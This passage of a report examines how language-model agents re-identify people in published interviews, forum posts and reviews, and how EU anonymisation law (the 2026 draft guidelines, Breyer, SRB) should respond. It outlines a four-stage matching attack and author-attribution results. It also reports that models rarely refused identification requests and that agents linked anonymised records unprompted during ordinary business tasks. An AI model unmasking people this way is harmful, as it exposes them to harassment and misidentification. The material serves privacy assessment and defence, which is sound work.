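Professors were the easiest to find, with an average recall of 51% for confident answers, and actors were the hardest, with 6%. A professor's university, field and publications are all online and together point to one person, whereas an actor shares each film with a whole cast. Journalists, filmmakers and company founders made up over 40% of the sample, so the 47% is weak evidence of how easily a nurse or a bus driver could be found. The 3.4% from the real interviews is a better guide to ordinary professionals, though it leaves out anyone the agent found only once or twice.

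### One account among 89,000

A web search gives one result per person, and nobody can see how the search engine reached it. Lermen and colleagues therefore also built an attack on two fixed collections, looking for the people behind 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. This let them vary how cautious the attacker was.

The attack has four stages. In the extraction stage, a model condenses each person's posts into a short description. The search stage turns the descriptions into lists of numbers, so that similar descriptions lie close together, and picks the 100 accounts nearest to the target. In the reasoning stage, a model compares these accounts with the target and chooses one or none, and a stronger model checks the choice. The calibration stage discards every match below a chosen level of confidence. Raising that level reduces the number of wrong matches but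 also the total number of matches.

The researchers compared this with an adapted version of the Netflix method and repeated the comparison on two sets of Reddit users. They split each Reddit user's posts in half and treated the halves as separate accounts.

| What the attack had to match | People sought | Pool | Netflix method, recall at 99% precision | Language models, recall at 99% precision | Language models, recall at 90% precision |
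|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profile to Hacker News account | 987 | 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% | 54.2% |
| Posts in a general film forum to posts in specialist ones | 9,781 | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Reddit posts before and after a one-year gap | 5,000 | 10,000 | 0.2% | 38.4% | 67.3% |

Most of the improvement came from reasoning. On the LinkedIn profiles, the search stage alone reached a recall of only 4.4% at 99% precision, compared with 45.1% when reasoning was added. The 45.1% is uncertain, because the same paper reports 33% for the full pool in an analysis of different pool sizes.

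The near-zero figures for the Netflix method reflect the data it was given. The method needs ratings, and the researchers had to give it what a model could extract from prose. In the film forums, the two halves of a user's comments shared an average of only 2.5 films, and the model often had to guess the rating from the tone of a comment. The language models struggled there too. At 90% precision, they found 3.1% of users with a single film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more.

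Ko and colleagues made a fairer comparison by using the original Netflix ratings. Given two ratings with errors mixed in, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 picked the right subscriber from a pool of 1,000 in 79.2% of cases, against 56.0% for the older method. With eight ratings, the figures were 99.0% and 98.3%. Claude 4.5 did no better than the older method with two ratings. For tabular data, then, the main benefit is less labour, because a plain English request replaced an algorithm that experts had designed and tuned.

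The same team gave an agent 40 search histories from AOL's 2006 release, choosing ones with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or unusual interests. The agent named ten people whose identities the researchers could corroborate from public sources.

### When most targets are not in the pool

All three matching tests by Lermen and colleagues looked only for people who were in the pool. An attacker usually doesn't know whether the target is in the pool. Most people on LinkedIn have no Hacker News account, and an attack that looks for one may still return someone else's.

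Suppose an attacker uses the LinkedIn attack, set to 99% precision, to look for 10,000 people. If all of them are in the pool, the attack correctly finds 45.1%, or 4,510. At that precision, it also guesses wrongly for about 46 people, or 0.46%. Now suppose that only one person in a hundred is in the pool and the rate of wrong guesses stays the same.

| | All 10,000 in the pool | 100 of 10,000 in the pool |
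|---|---|---|
| Right names | 4,510 | 45 |
| Wrong names | 46 | 46 |
| Precision | 99% | About 50% |

The attack works as well as before, but there are far fewer people for it to find. A match would now fall just short of the "more probable than not" standard that California sets for a probabilistic identifier. The attack would still be very useful, because the attacker would have 91 names to check by hand instead of 10,000. The 46 people wrongly named could be harassed over something a stranger wrote.

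Lermen and colleagues expect the rate of wrong guesses to carry over from their test profiles to ordinary ones, even if recall does not. They also point out that an attacker can demand more certainty before naming anyone. From the Reddit test with the one-year gap, they estimate that when only one target in 10,000 is in the pool, the attack could still find 9% of those who are, at 90% precision. Their test was too small to support this estimate. Among a million targets, 100 would be in the pool and the attack would find nine, so to reach 90% precision it could name only one person wrongly. The test included only 5,000 people without a match, so even if the attack had named none of them, the true rate of wrong names could be as high as 600 in a million.

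The size of the pool matters less. Recall at 90% precision was 68.3% with 1,000 Hacker News accounts and 55.2% with 89,000. Each tenfold increase lowered recall by about nine percentage points. If that continued, recall would be about 45% among a million accounts and 27% among 100 million, though the researchers tested no pools near those sizes.

### Naming the writer of a single text

An attacker may not need to search. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models one text, without web access or a list of candidates, and asked who wrote it. Their main test used 15,136 reviews that researchers had written anonymously for a machine-learning conference in 2020. Neither the reviews nor the names of who wrote each one had been public, and only the team member who had helped run the conference handled them. Claude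 Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, named the reviewer 55% of the time. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, it was right 76% of the time when the question included the conference's public list of reviewers.

The model can do this because its training data included other things the reviewers had written, so the more someone has published, the more likely it is to recognise them. It gave the right username for 31% of recent Reddit comments. The figure was 69% when the user had written more than 500 posts in that forum over the past year, and 2% when the user had written none. For short stories by writers without a profile on the book site Goodreads, it named the writer 4% of the time. A model's answer when asked how well it knows a name predicts fairly well whether it can recognise that person's writing.

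The model's confidence estimates were cautious. When it put its confidence at 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time. Deleting old posts does not protect a writer from a model that has already learned from them. Deletion could also fail to protect a person who has never posted under a real name, if the model connects their new text with an old pseudonym.

### Rewriting the text first

A publisher can try to edit a text so that an agent has nothing to search for. Most tools blank out names, dates and places. Wen and Li applied one to 143 of their artificial interviews, each of which at least one model had solved. At least one of 12 attackers still succeeded on 85.3% of them, because a description of a job, a project and a period of years contains few words that such a tool blanks out.

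Replacing true details with false ones worked better, cutting the attackers' average success rate from 75.1% to 34.2%. Some models treated the resulting contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person. The method also defeats the purpose of publishing interviews, since researchers cannot tell the true details from the invented ones.

Staab and colleagues adapted the attack into a defence. One model tries to infer the author's traits, a second rewrites the passages that revealed them, and they repeat this until the first model can no longer infer the traits or a set number of rounds has passed. After three rounds, inference accuracy fell from 66.3% to 45.3%. In a study with 50 people, readers preferred the rewritten texts to those from commercial anonymisation tools. But the first model infers traits without searching the web.

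In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) used an agent with web access to find which details in an interview lead to the person. A model then rewrites only those passages in several versions, and the method selects the version that reveals least, or the one that keeps more of the content if two are equal. The test covered 53 of the Anthropic interviews that agents could identify. After a standard tool had removed names, three attackers still identified between 26 and 40 of them. They identified 10 to 12 after Staab's method and between none and seven after the new method, which kept 72% to 76% of the information that the researchers wanted to preserve.

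These are the best results for any defence that keeps the text usable, but all three attacking models were older than those Desai and colleagues tested. When Desai and colleagues tried rewriting anonymous reviews to disguise the writers, the share that two models could attribute fell from about 41% to about 15%. For scientific papers, one model's success rate fell only from 34.7% to 31.4%, because a paper's subject reveals who wrote it and an honest rewrite has to keep the subject.

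Differential privacy works well for counts and averages but has so far done badly with prose. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) tested a method that replaces words at random, with ε set to 100 for each word. An ε that high allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 2.7 × 10⁴³, which is practically no protection. The method still made the conversations unintelligible, and it hid users' identities barely better than other defences did.

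### Time, cost and labour

In *OC v Commission*, the Court of Justice did not consider about an hour of reading disproportionate under the *Breyer* test, which looks at time, cost and labour. An agent that takes a few minutes and costs a few dollars is well within that. Li had similar success by typing requests into ordinary chatbots with web search, so it is also hard to argue that the attack needs rare skills, as Hamburg's data protection authority did about extracting data from models.

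A publisher also cannot rely on AI companies to refuse requests to identify people. The models that Desai and colleagues tested declined fewer than 2% of requests, and two of the five best set-ups in Wen and Li's test used models that anyone can download and run without a provider. The argument that re-identification would take disproportionate effort has therefore lost most of its force for detailed free text on the open web, such as interviews, forum posts or court decisions.

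Low cost also means an attacker needs less motive. When identifying someone took a day's work, an attacker needed a strong reason, such as the public interest in an alleged fraud that the Court considered in *OC v Commission*. At $4 a person, mild curiosity or a plan to sell advertising is enough, and an attacker can process a whole forum without being interested in anyone in particular.

An attempt to identify someone can be cheap and still be unlikely to succeed. If 43 of 1,250 interviews lead to a person, the other 1,207 may well be anonymous. But the publisher does not know in advance which interviews are traceable, and in *Breyer* the Court did not separate the traceable visitors from the rest. It is therefore sensible to treat the whole collection as personal data until someone has tested it. A publisher could run an agent on all 1,250 interviews for $5,000, at $4 each, and remove or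 rewrite those whose speakers it identifies.

The result of such a test would soon be out of date. On the same Reddit comments, Claude Opus 5.5 named 17% of the authors, and Fable 5.2, released less than two months later, named 31%. This matters most for published text, which nobody can take back. The European Data Protection Board comments on AI agents in its 2026 draft guidelines.

Coded text held by a recipient raises the same problem on a smaller scale. The comments that Deloitte received in the SRB case were free text, and an agent could now try to identify who wrote each of the 1,104 for a total of $1,104 to $4,416. Short comments about a bank valuation probably reveal little about their writers, but a firm in Deloitte's position can no longer assume this without checking.

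### Tables behind access controls

None of the experiments shows that agents can identify people in a table they cannot reach, because the researchers used data that anyone could download or gave the agents the files. To identify patients in a table of coded prescriptions on a hospital's server, an outsider would first have to get into the server, and a language model's skill at searching does not by itself make that easier. The web also offers little to compare the table with, since few patients post the dates of their prescriptions.

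The experiments still matter to secure research environments. Staff there can keep other datasets out, but a language model has already learned some of what is on the web. With web search switched off, three of the models that Wen and Li tested named 15% to 28% of the people in the artificial interviews. Those people had a public presence, whereas a model will know nothing about most patients, so the risk is greatest for doctors' notes about well-known people.

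The other finding is that agents can re-identify people without being asked to. Ko and colleagues gave agents two tables of ten rows each, one anonymised and one with identifiers such as customer numbers, and asked ordinary business questions, for example whether customers who write reviews spend more. Exactly one person appeared in both tables. Claude 4.5 linked that person's records in about three-quarters of the cases and GPT-5 in 13%, though matching such small tables is much easier than matching real hospital files. An instruction to protect privacy cut Claude's rate to 7% and slightly reduced its success at the business task. The instruction would not stop an attacker, who would leave it out, but it would suit a secure environment where the staff decide which agents researchers may use and how to set them up.

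## The 2026 draft EU guidelines on anonymisation

On 7 July 2026 the European Data Protection Board adopted a draft of *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, which will replace the 2014 opinion once the board finalises it. Public comment closed on 30 October, and in early December the July draft was the only known version. Finalising can take a year. The board opened its guidelines on the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, for comment in September 2025 and adopted the final text in September 2026, according to the version history in *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026).

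The guidelines will not bind the courts, but the national authorities that make up the board will probably apply them. A holder that judged its data anonymous under the 2014 opinion need not repeat the assessment, though the board calls periodic checks good practice. That concession is hard to reconcile with the board's view that identification gets easier over time. For example, a holder that assessed a collection of interviews in 2016 could not have tested it against an AI agent that searches the web.

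### Two questions for each holder

Under the legal test, data is anonymous if it does not relate to a natural person, or if the person it relates to is neither identified nor identifiable.

Information can relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect. A medical record is about the patient. The value of a house relates to its owner when the tax office uses it to calculate the owner's bill. When a company tracks its taxis to plan better routes, their positions relate to the drivers because they also show who is taking a break.

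Participants at the board's event in December 2025 disagreed about whether singling people out amounts to identifying them. Under the board's definition, it does if it lets someone treat them differently from others. In one of the board's examples, several websites tell an advertising company which pages each visitor viewed and attach a code computed from the visitor's device. The company gets no names, but the visitors are identifiable to it because it uses the codes to follow them from site to site and choose their adverts.

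The same data can be anonymous for one holder and personal for another, as the Court held in the SRB case, so the board first asks for whom the data is meant to be anonymous. The assessment leaves out people who cannot access the data and have no link to anyone who can.

Lawyers disagreed about what the SRB judgment means for data that a recipient might pass on to someone who can decode it. The board qualifies the Court's phrase "cannot be ruled out" by treating data as personal for a transfer, and for whatever the new recipient does with it, only if the first holder is reasonably likely to be able to make that transfer. This excludes purely hypothetical transfers, such as one to an imaginary debt collector. But a holder that can pass the data on meets the condition even if it doesn't plan to, so the condition may not help a market researcher much if they are free to sell the shop's coded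 file.

A dataset is anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant for every person in it. Otherwise the GDPR covers all of it, unless the holder handles the anonymous part separately. So if even one of the interviews Anthropic published can be traced to its speaker, the GDPR covers the whole collection for as long as the interviews stay in the same file.

### Motive, crime and contracts

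The European Data Protection Board lists five objective factors for deciding which means of identifying people are reasonably likely to be used: the properties of the data, the context in which the holder releases or uses it, the additional information that would identify people, the cost and time needed to get that information, and the technology available now or reasonably foreseeable. Means can involve more than one step. If a business partner lacks the skill to re-identify people but could easily hire someone who has it, the partner has the means.

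The board warns holders against arguing that nobody would want to identify the people in their data. Motives are hard to prove and can change, and identification can happen by accident or by court order. However, a holder may weigh what the re-identified data would be worth to an attacker against the cost and the risks the attacker would run. Data can be valuable without being sensitive, as when an advertiser learns someone's hobby.

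In *OC v Commission*, the Court treated the public's interest in an alleged fraud as making identification more likely. The board's warning is compatible with that, because it mainly stops holders from arguing that a lack of interest makes identification unlikely. Still, a well-advised holder will say "it would not be worth anyone's while" rather than "nobody would want to", which is nearly the same argument.

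The board also answers the question that *Breyer* left open, whether a legal ban is enough to rule out a means of identification. Holders can generally assume that people obey the law, unless there is sufficient evidence of a concrete risk that someone will break it. Such evidence includes weak enforcement, gains that outweigh the penalties, poorly protected data and earlier breaches in comparable situations.

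In the board's example, a media company wants to give a local authority information that can identify people only when combined with the company's files. The authority obeys the law and will not break into the company's servers, so the information is anonymous for the authority. But criminals outside the EU might intercept the information. They could probably get the files too, because the company's security is out of date and hackers have already attacked it and other media companies. The company decides to upgrade its network and then test the data again.

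This is close to the reading of *Breyer* under which a ban matters only as far as it works, but the starting assumption favours holders, so a hospital does not have to rule out every imaginable crime. The weakness is that the company that wants to call its data anonymous holds much of the evidence of a concrete risk, such as the state of its servers. Most companies would be less open about their failings than the media company in the example.

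The example also shows that whether data is anonymous can depend on how it is secured, a point the French authority denied in the Cegedim Santé case. The board writes elsewhere that if a holder properly secures data, only authorised users can access it by means reasonably likely to be used. Restricting access is not enough by itself, because the holder must still examine what the authorised users could find out.

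Under the draft guidelines, a contractual ban on re-identification does not count as a prohibition by law, since the parties can change the contract or ignore it. Contracts may complement technical measures but not replace them, and the contracts must be reliable, verifiable and enforceable. California, by contrast, makes such contracts a condition of the exemption.

The board had taken a more favourable view of contracts two months earlier, in a case about Google. Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, Google must share anonymised search and click data with rival search engines. In a letter to the European Commission, the board's chair, Talus (2026), accepted that contractual measures could reduce the remaining risk of re-identification, because the Commission would impose them in a legally binding decision. Talus still required changes to the data itself to provide most of the protection,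 and the remaining risk to be insignificant.

Rijo (2026) reports in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says* that the Brussels lawyer Peter Craddock thinks the board holds the Commission to a looser standard than everyone else. The difference is small for contracts. One of the board's objections to contracts does not apply, because Google and its rivals cannot renegotiate a term that a regulator has imposed.

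Craddock also objects that the letter requires anonymity only for the people who typed the searches. The GDPR still protects anyone whose name appears in a search. Under the board's own rule on mixed datasets, the whole file would therefore still be personal data, and Google's rivals would have to treat it as such.

### Three criteria and what follows from failing one

The technical part of the draft revises the three criteria from 2014. Data meets the first, No Record Isolation, if it contains no combination of values that is unique to one person. A record includes everything in the data that is known to concern the same person, even if spread over many rows. A code that connects a patient's twenty visits therefore creates one long record, which will almost certainly be unique.

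*Anonymisation After SRB*, by the policy blogger digidata, summarises the second criterion, No Linkage, as whether someone can match a record with another about the same person in a different dataset. The board expects data to meet this criterion if nobody has recorded the same or similar information elsewhere. Examples are opinion poll answers without details such as age and postcode, and measurements of a bodily state that changes over time, if many patients have similar values. The third criterion, No Inference, concerns what someone can deduce.

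Data that meets all three criteria can "safely" count as anonymous. If it fails one, the holder has to continue the analysis:

1. If a record is unique, could someone use it, perhaps with other data, to single out the person it concerns?
2. If someone can link the data to another dataset, does the combination identify anyone?
3. If it does not, does the combined data meet all three criteria?

The 2014 opinion contradicted itself on whether data had to meet every criterion to be anonymous. The board has decided that they need not, which favours data holders. For example, some of the comments that Deloitte received were unique, so they would fail the first criterion, but they could still be anonymous for Deloitte if none of them led to its author.

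On 23 September 2026 Italy's data protection authority fined the Italian arm of IQVIA, a health data company, €7 million for unlawfully processing patients' data. Rock Consultancy's *Italian Regulator Fines IQVIA €7 Million* (2026) concludes that data protection law applies in full if someone can still single out a person. Under the draft guidelines, that is correct only if singling out means reaching a person, not just finding a unique row.

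The first criterion has a gap that Cohen and Nissim had pointed out in the 2014 version. A data holder can generally test the criterion by looking only at the published data, so a table passes if at least three people share each row. But the attacker Cohen and Nissim describe can often use such a table to isolate one person in the original records.

### When an inference counts

The European Data Protection Board counts an inference against a dataset only if it is both specific and meaningful, because no useful data could be anonymous if every inference counted. An inference is specific if it concerns a single identified or identifiable person. It is meaningful if using it could affect that person's rights and interests, and if it depends on the data under test and could not have come from general knowledge or data about the population at large.

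Suppose a bank's old loan records show that people with certain traits often fail to repay. The bank applies this pattern to a new customer and concludes that she is a bad risk. The conclusion is personal data about her, but it does not make the old records personal data, because she was never in them.

When a person's records are in the data, it is harder to decide whether an inference is about that person or about people in general. The best method is to trace how someone reached the inference. If that is impossible, for example because an opaque program made it, the holder can run the anonymisation twice, once on all the original records and once without the person's. An inference that works equally well both times is about people in general, but if it works only with the person's records, it depends on them and the data fails the test. Differential privacy uses the same comparison and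 guarantees a limit on how much one person's records can change the results. If the holder has already deleted the original data, it can try to show that general knowledge would have led to the same inference.

The invented Paris hospital shows how the comparison works. The neighbour could infer Marc's diagnosis from its table because all three patients born in the 1960s had diabetes. Without Marc, only five patients would remain, too few for two groups of three, so the hospital would have to publish a single group with two cases of diabetes and three of asthma. The neighbour could not tell from that group what Marc has. The inference therefore depends on Marc's record, so the table fails the test.

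If a fourth patient born in the 1960s also has diabetes, three patients remain in Marc's group when the hospital leaves him out, and the published table still shows only diabetes for that decade. The neighbour draws the same conclusion with or without Marc's record, so the table would pass the comparison even though it reveals his illness. The board's definition avoids this result, because "the population at large" means a large group that someone knows only through a sample, and three patients of one hospital are not such a group. The comparison is therefore reliable when data fails it, but a holder whose data passes must also check how large the remaining group is.

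### Six engineers and two approaches

Totals can also reveal individuals. In another of the board's examples, a company publishes its total pay for each category of employee, including €550,000 a year for engineers. According to an internal report, the company has six engineers, five of whom make up the Product Engineering team, which costs €480,000. Anyone with both documents can subtract one total from the other and learn that the sixth engineer earns €70,000.

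The inference is specific if readers know or can find out who the only engineer outside the team is. It is meaningful because a salary affects someone's interests and because the result depends on that engineer's record. If the company left the record out, the published total would be €480,000 and the subtraction would give zero.

The company could round the published total to the nearest €50,000. The true total could then be anything from €525,000 to €575,000, and the sixth salary anything from €45,000 to €95,000. Under another of the board's rules, that range is too narrow if an attacker's result, even an inexact one, is close and certain enough for someone to distinguish the person and treat them differently. The board sets no numerical threshold for how close or certain the result must be.

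The outcome also depends on which of two approaches the company uses. Under the simplified approach, the company ignores differences in the information people can obtain. The published total fails because someone has the internal report. Under the contextual approach, the company considers each relevant person or organisation separately. If the report stays inside the company and nobody else can learn its contents, the total fails only for those with access to the report. If the report is public, the total fails for everyone.

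The contextual approach applies the full legal test, but a holder that overlooks what somebody knows can wrongly call its data anonymous. The simplified approach leads to the opposite mistake, treating anonymous data as personal. It looks like the absolute approach that the Court rejected, but it is voluntary, and a regulator or claimant cannot use it to prove that data is personal. The board suggests starting with the simplified approach and switching to the contextual one if the data fails the simplified test.

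Another example shows how much the contextual approach can depend on one assumption. A research institute holds a table with each patient's sex, year of birth, shortened postcode and diagnosis. It has deleted the original data and has excellent security, but still assumes that the table might leak through a mistake or a theft. Someone could match a patient to the table only if they knew that the patient was in it, as relatives might. The institute concludes that a leak is extremely unlikely to reach such people. That may be true if a hacker sells the file privately, but if the hacker posted it online, relatives and neighbours could read it. The board notes that such conclusions need careful reasoning.

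### What remains of "disproportionate effort"

Under *Breyer*, identification that would take a disproportionate amount of time, cost and labour does not make data personal. The European Data Protection Board leaves little room for this defence. It finds that most documented techniques need few resources and run in a reasonable time on ordinary computers, and that an attacker can rent the computing power for the more demanding ones. It says time and cost "would not generally be prohibitive", and it expects AI agents to reduce them further.

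The board still considers time and cost relevant where the additional information is scattered or hard to find, though it warns that AI may shorten the search if the sources are public. Recital 26 covers the cost and time of identification as a whole, whereas the board's list of factors covers only the cost and time of getting the additional information.

The 2026 experiments support this for free text, since an agent could look for the speaker of a detailed interview for a few dollars. Other data is still protected, but seldom by the effort that identification would take. Security and the law protect a table of coded prescriptions. If nobody else recorded a bodily measurement, identifying the person from it is impossible because there is no matching record to find.

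Effort can still be decisive when sources are open but slow. An attacker might, for example, be able to identify the people in a historical dataset only by writing to 300 town halls, each of which takes a month to answer and charges €20. An agent can write all the letters in an afternoon, but it cannot make the town halls answer sooner, and the fees come to €6,000. A court might consider that disproportionate for one name but not for a whole register that an insurer wanted to buy. This defence gets weaker as more archives go online.

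A better argument for many holders will be that attacks give unreliable results. In one of the board's examples, someone tries to infer the salaries of all employees in a big organisation but gets only one right and cannot tell which. That does not violate the third criterion. But an attack that works against only one person counts if the attacker can tell it worked. Language models can often distinguish correct matches from wrong ones, as Wen and Li found, though wrong names become much more common when most targets are absent from the data being searched.

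### Whether the board has given up irreversibility

The 2014 opinion demanded anonymisation "as permanent as erasure". The board's legal test requires only that the likelihood of identification be insignificant, and the board expects that likelihood to rise. If it becomes significant, the data is personal again and the holder is accountable for what it does with the data. Data can count as anonymous even if the holder keeps the original, which the 2014 opinion ruled out for records of individual events. Irreversibility is no longer a legal condition, although the European Commission's public explanation of the GDPR still requires it.

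In practice a publisher has to come close to it. Nobody can recall a published file, so the assessment on the day of publication must cover all later attacks. The board recommends safety margins for the contextual approach but does not specify how many years they should cover. It limits the recital's "technological developments" to reasonably foreseeable ones. That standard is hard to apply when success rates can rise sharply between two models released less than two months apart.

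digidata objects that the board leaves the practical questions about time open. How often must a holder reassess its data, and who is responsible after someone has passed it on? What happens if a breach at another company releases the information that makes identification possible? The board's main answer is that reassessment is good practice "wherever possible and as appropriate". It also addresses security incidents, after which the organisation that suffered the breach must work out whether it has duties under the GDPR. A recipient whose data becomes personal because of someone else's breach may never hear of it, and would then be breaking the law without knowing.

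### The UK's motivated intruder

The UK's data protection authority has a more concrete test, based on an imaginary intruder who starts out knowing nothing about the people in the data but wants to identify one of them. The intruder is reasonably competent, uses the internet, libraries and public records, and may question people who could know more. The basic test assumes no specialist knowledge, special equipment or crime. If the intruder would probably fail, that is good evidence that the data is anonymous. The standard behind the test is similar to the EU's. *Introduction to Anonymisation* (2021), a guide to UK practice by the privacy software company Privitar and the law firm Bristows, describes the UK standard as a "sufficiently low" risk of re-identification.

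| | UK's motivated intruder | EU draft |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Always present | Its absence is a weak argument |
| Knowledge at the start | None about the people in the data | Whatever each relevant person knows, including neighbours |
| Skill | That of a competent amateur | Up to that of police and intelligence agencies, where relevant |
| Crime | Left out | Left out unless evidence shows a concrete risk |

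The advantage of the UK test is that a data holder can carry it out by hiring someone to play the intruder, or now by asking an AI agent to do so. Agents have also made the test harder to pass, although its wording has not changed, because a competent amateur can use them too.

Its disadvantage is that it can miss people with inside knowledge. Marc's neighbour already knows that Marc was a patient at the hospital and needs no skill. The intruder might find this out by asking around, but only after choosing Marc as a target. The EU draft covers the neighbour from the start, provided he could get hold of the table.

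### Objections from lawyers and others

Several law firms have welcomed the draft's structure. Inside Privacy finds the board still cautious but its framework more practical than before. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons says that following the board's steps and documenting the conclusions "will materially reduce the risk of breach", though this advice assumes that the data holder has the staff to do so. digidata calls the draft a good legal map but a poor engineering standard, because it does not tell a small company or a hospital which technique to use or how much testing is enough.

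The same blogger accepts the board's approach in principle but complains of "adversarial sprawl". The board's list of people who might identify someone includes dishonest employees, neighbours, journalists, police, foreign intelligence agencies and criminals, and a nervous holder will feel obliged to consider them all. The board adds that not all of them matter in every case, and that a holder can ignore illegal means, such as those criminals might use, until there is evidence of a concrete risk.

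There is no such threshold for authorities that act lawfully, and the objection is strong here. The police could order the market researcher to hand over the shop's coded file, and the shop to hand over the list of names. The board writes that legal access to additional information is clearly a means reasonably likely to be used, and that a holder can identify people indirectly by giving the data to someone who has the means. On a literal reading, coded data would be personal for almost any recipient that the police could order to disclose it, and the SRB judgment would have little effect. The board can hardly intend this, because its example of a hospital that sends patient records to an independent research institute would then be pointless. But it does not explain where the limit lies.

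The draft accepts that data can be anonymous for one recipient and personal for another. For companies that process data for others, this is "heavily caveated", according to Slaughter and May's *Anonymous to whom*, because they have to adopt their client's position on whether the data is personal. digidata defends this rule as a way to stop companies from evading the law by outsourcing, but would like lighter duties for processors that are technically unable to identify anyone.

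*It's all 'relative'* (Chatzitheodorou, 2026) describes a case that the board does not address. A hospital removes the names from patients' complete genomes and shares them with an institute that studies rare diseases. The institute has no key, but a genome can identify a patient through a relative's genetic data, which neither organisation holds. Keeping the genomes away from relatives does not help, because the relatives' data may be available elsewhere.

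The board's general rules provide part of an answer. Every genome is unique, except those of identical twins, so the data fails the first criterion and needs further analysis. The holder must then consider additional information from others, including family members, and how likely the institute is to obtain it. The answer could change whenever a patient's cousin uploads a DNA test to a public genealogy site. The answer determines whether the institute needs a legal ground for its research and whether the hospital may deposit the genomes in an open archive.

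Digital rights groups had aimed their main objections at the SRB judgment and the Commission's reform proposal, which both preceded the draft. The board has not adopted EDRi's view that coded data remains personal, since it accepts that such data can be anonymous for an independent recipient. *Context Is Not a Loophole* (digidata, 2026) calls much of the groups' response "politically understandable, but legally poor" and warns that if anonymising brings no legal benefit, companies will go on using personal data. But the groups' practical worry remains, because a holder makes the contextual assessment itself and need not publish it.

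digidata's own proposal is a presumption. If a holder uses recognised methods, documents its attempts at re-identification, controls access and submits to an independent audit, the law should treat its data as anonymous for the recipients and purposes it has specified, until someone proves otherwise. This would make life easier for hospitals and small companies, but it would also shift the burden of proof to people like Ewa, who seldom know that a file about them exists. The board cannot create such a presumption through guidelines, because only the EU's legislature can change who has to prove what.

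## The Digital Omnibus: the attempt to rewrite the definition

On 19 November 2025, more than seven months before the European Data Protection Board published its draft guidelines, the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data. The change was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and to the EU's rules on cookies, data sharing and the reporting of cyber incidents. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, the package follows from the Commission's promise to lighten the regulatory burden while keeping the EU's high standards. It becomes law only if the Parliament and the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments vote, agree on a text.

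### Three new sentences in Article 4(1)

The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's wording. The Commission wanted to add three sentences to the definition:

1. Information about a person "is not necessarily personal data for every other person or entity" merely because somebody else can identify that person.
2. Information is not personal for an entity that cannot identify the person, considering "the means reasonably likely to be used by that entity".
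3. An entity that cannot identify the person does not hold personal data "merely because a potential subsequent recipient" can do so.

In a new recital, the Commission described its changes to the GDPR as clarification and simplification that preserve "the same level of data protection". That description is accurate for the opening sentence of the proposed change to the definition, which restates what the Court of Justice had held in the SRB case eleven weeks earlier. The sentence would have put the relative approach into an article, so nobody could have argued that Article 4(1) does not specify who does the identifying.

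The sentence about an entity's own means goes further than the Court did. Recital 26 also counts means that "another person" is reasonably likely to use, and the Court only narrowed this to people who have, or may have, access to means of identification. The new wording would probably have changed nothing for the websites in *Breyer*, because an operator that can ask the authorities for a visitor's name has its own means of identifying the visitor. But suppose a website publishes a patient's account of her illness without knowing who she is, and her neighbours recognise her. In *OC v Commission*, the Court counted what readers with special knowledge could work out. Under the Commission's wording, only the website's means would count, so the account might not be personal data for the website.

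The sentence about later recipients departs most clearly from the case law. In the Scania case, the Court held that vehicle numbers can be personal data "indirectly" for a manufacturer that passes them to someone who can identify the owners, and in the SRB case it extended this to coded data. A court could reconcile the sentence with these rulings by reading "potential" as limiting it to recipients who are merely imaginable. The Commission's recital makes that difficult, because it states that passing the information on makes it personal data "only for those third parties who have such means".

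The recital also bears on whether a legal ban is enough to rule out a means of identification, a question *Breyer* left open. The Commission repeated the Court's formula and added an example of such a ban, the EU rule that forbids users of shared health data from re-identifying patients. It did not mention that somebody might break the rule, a possibility the board takes into account in its later draft.

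AI agents would have made the proposed exemption narrower than it looks. A company that holds detailed interviews and could cheaply have an agent search for the speakers has the means to identify them itself, so the interviews would have remained personal data for that company under the Commission's own wording. The exemption would mostly have helped holders of coded tables that can't be matched to anything on the web.

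### A broker between a supermarket and a bank

Suppose a supermarket sells a data broker a file of purchases by 50,000 customers, listed under their loyalty card numbers. The broker has no names and no way of getting them. It sells the file to a bank that issues a joint credit card with the supermarket and therefore knows who holds 8,000 of the loyalty cards. The bank can now see how much those 8,000 customers spend on alcohol.

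| Step | Under the Court's judgments | Under the Commission's text |
|---|---|---|
| The supermarket sells the file to the broker | Personal data for the supermarket | The same |
| The broker stores and analyses the file | Probably not personal data for the broker | Not personal data for the broker |
| The broker sells the file to the bank | Personal data for the purposes of the sale, so the broker needs a legal ground | Not personal data for the broker, so it has no duties |
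| The bank uses the file | Personal data for the bank | The same |

Only the third row differs in substance. The Commission could argue that the supermarket and the bank would both still need a legal ground, so the GDPR would apply at both ends of the chain. But the broker decides to sell to a buyer who can name the customers, and under the Commission's text the broker would not have to justify that decision to anyone.

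The gap is wider if the buyer is a foreign company that neither sells to people in the EU nor tracks them, because the GDPR does not apply to such a company. The EU's restrictions on sending personal data abroad would not stop the broker either, because for the broker the file would not be personal data. The customers could not object to the sale, and a data protection authority could not prohibit it. The word "merely" might help in an extreme case, where a broker chose the bank because of its list of names. A court could then find that the broker was making use of the bank's means and therefore had means of its own.

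### Technical criteria from the Commission

The Commission also proposed a new Article 41a, which would have let it set out "means and criteria" for deciding when pseudonymised data is no longer personal for certain entities. It would have done this through implementing acts, which are binding rules that the Commission adopts to carry out a law. A committee of national representatives supervises their adoption. The Commission would first have had to assess the available techniques and develop criteria for judging the risk of re-identification by "typical recipients" of data. The European Data Protection Board would have had eight weeks to give an opinion on each draft.

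A holder that met the criteria could have used this as part of its evidence that its data does not identify anyone. For a hospital or a small company, that would have been closer to an engineering standard than anything in the board's guidelines. An authority could still have relied on other evidence, so this would have been weaker than the presumption that the blogger digidata proposes.

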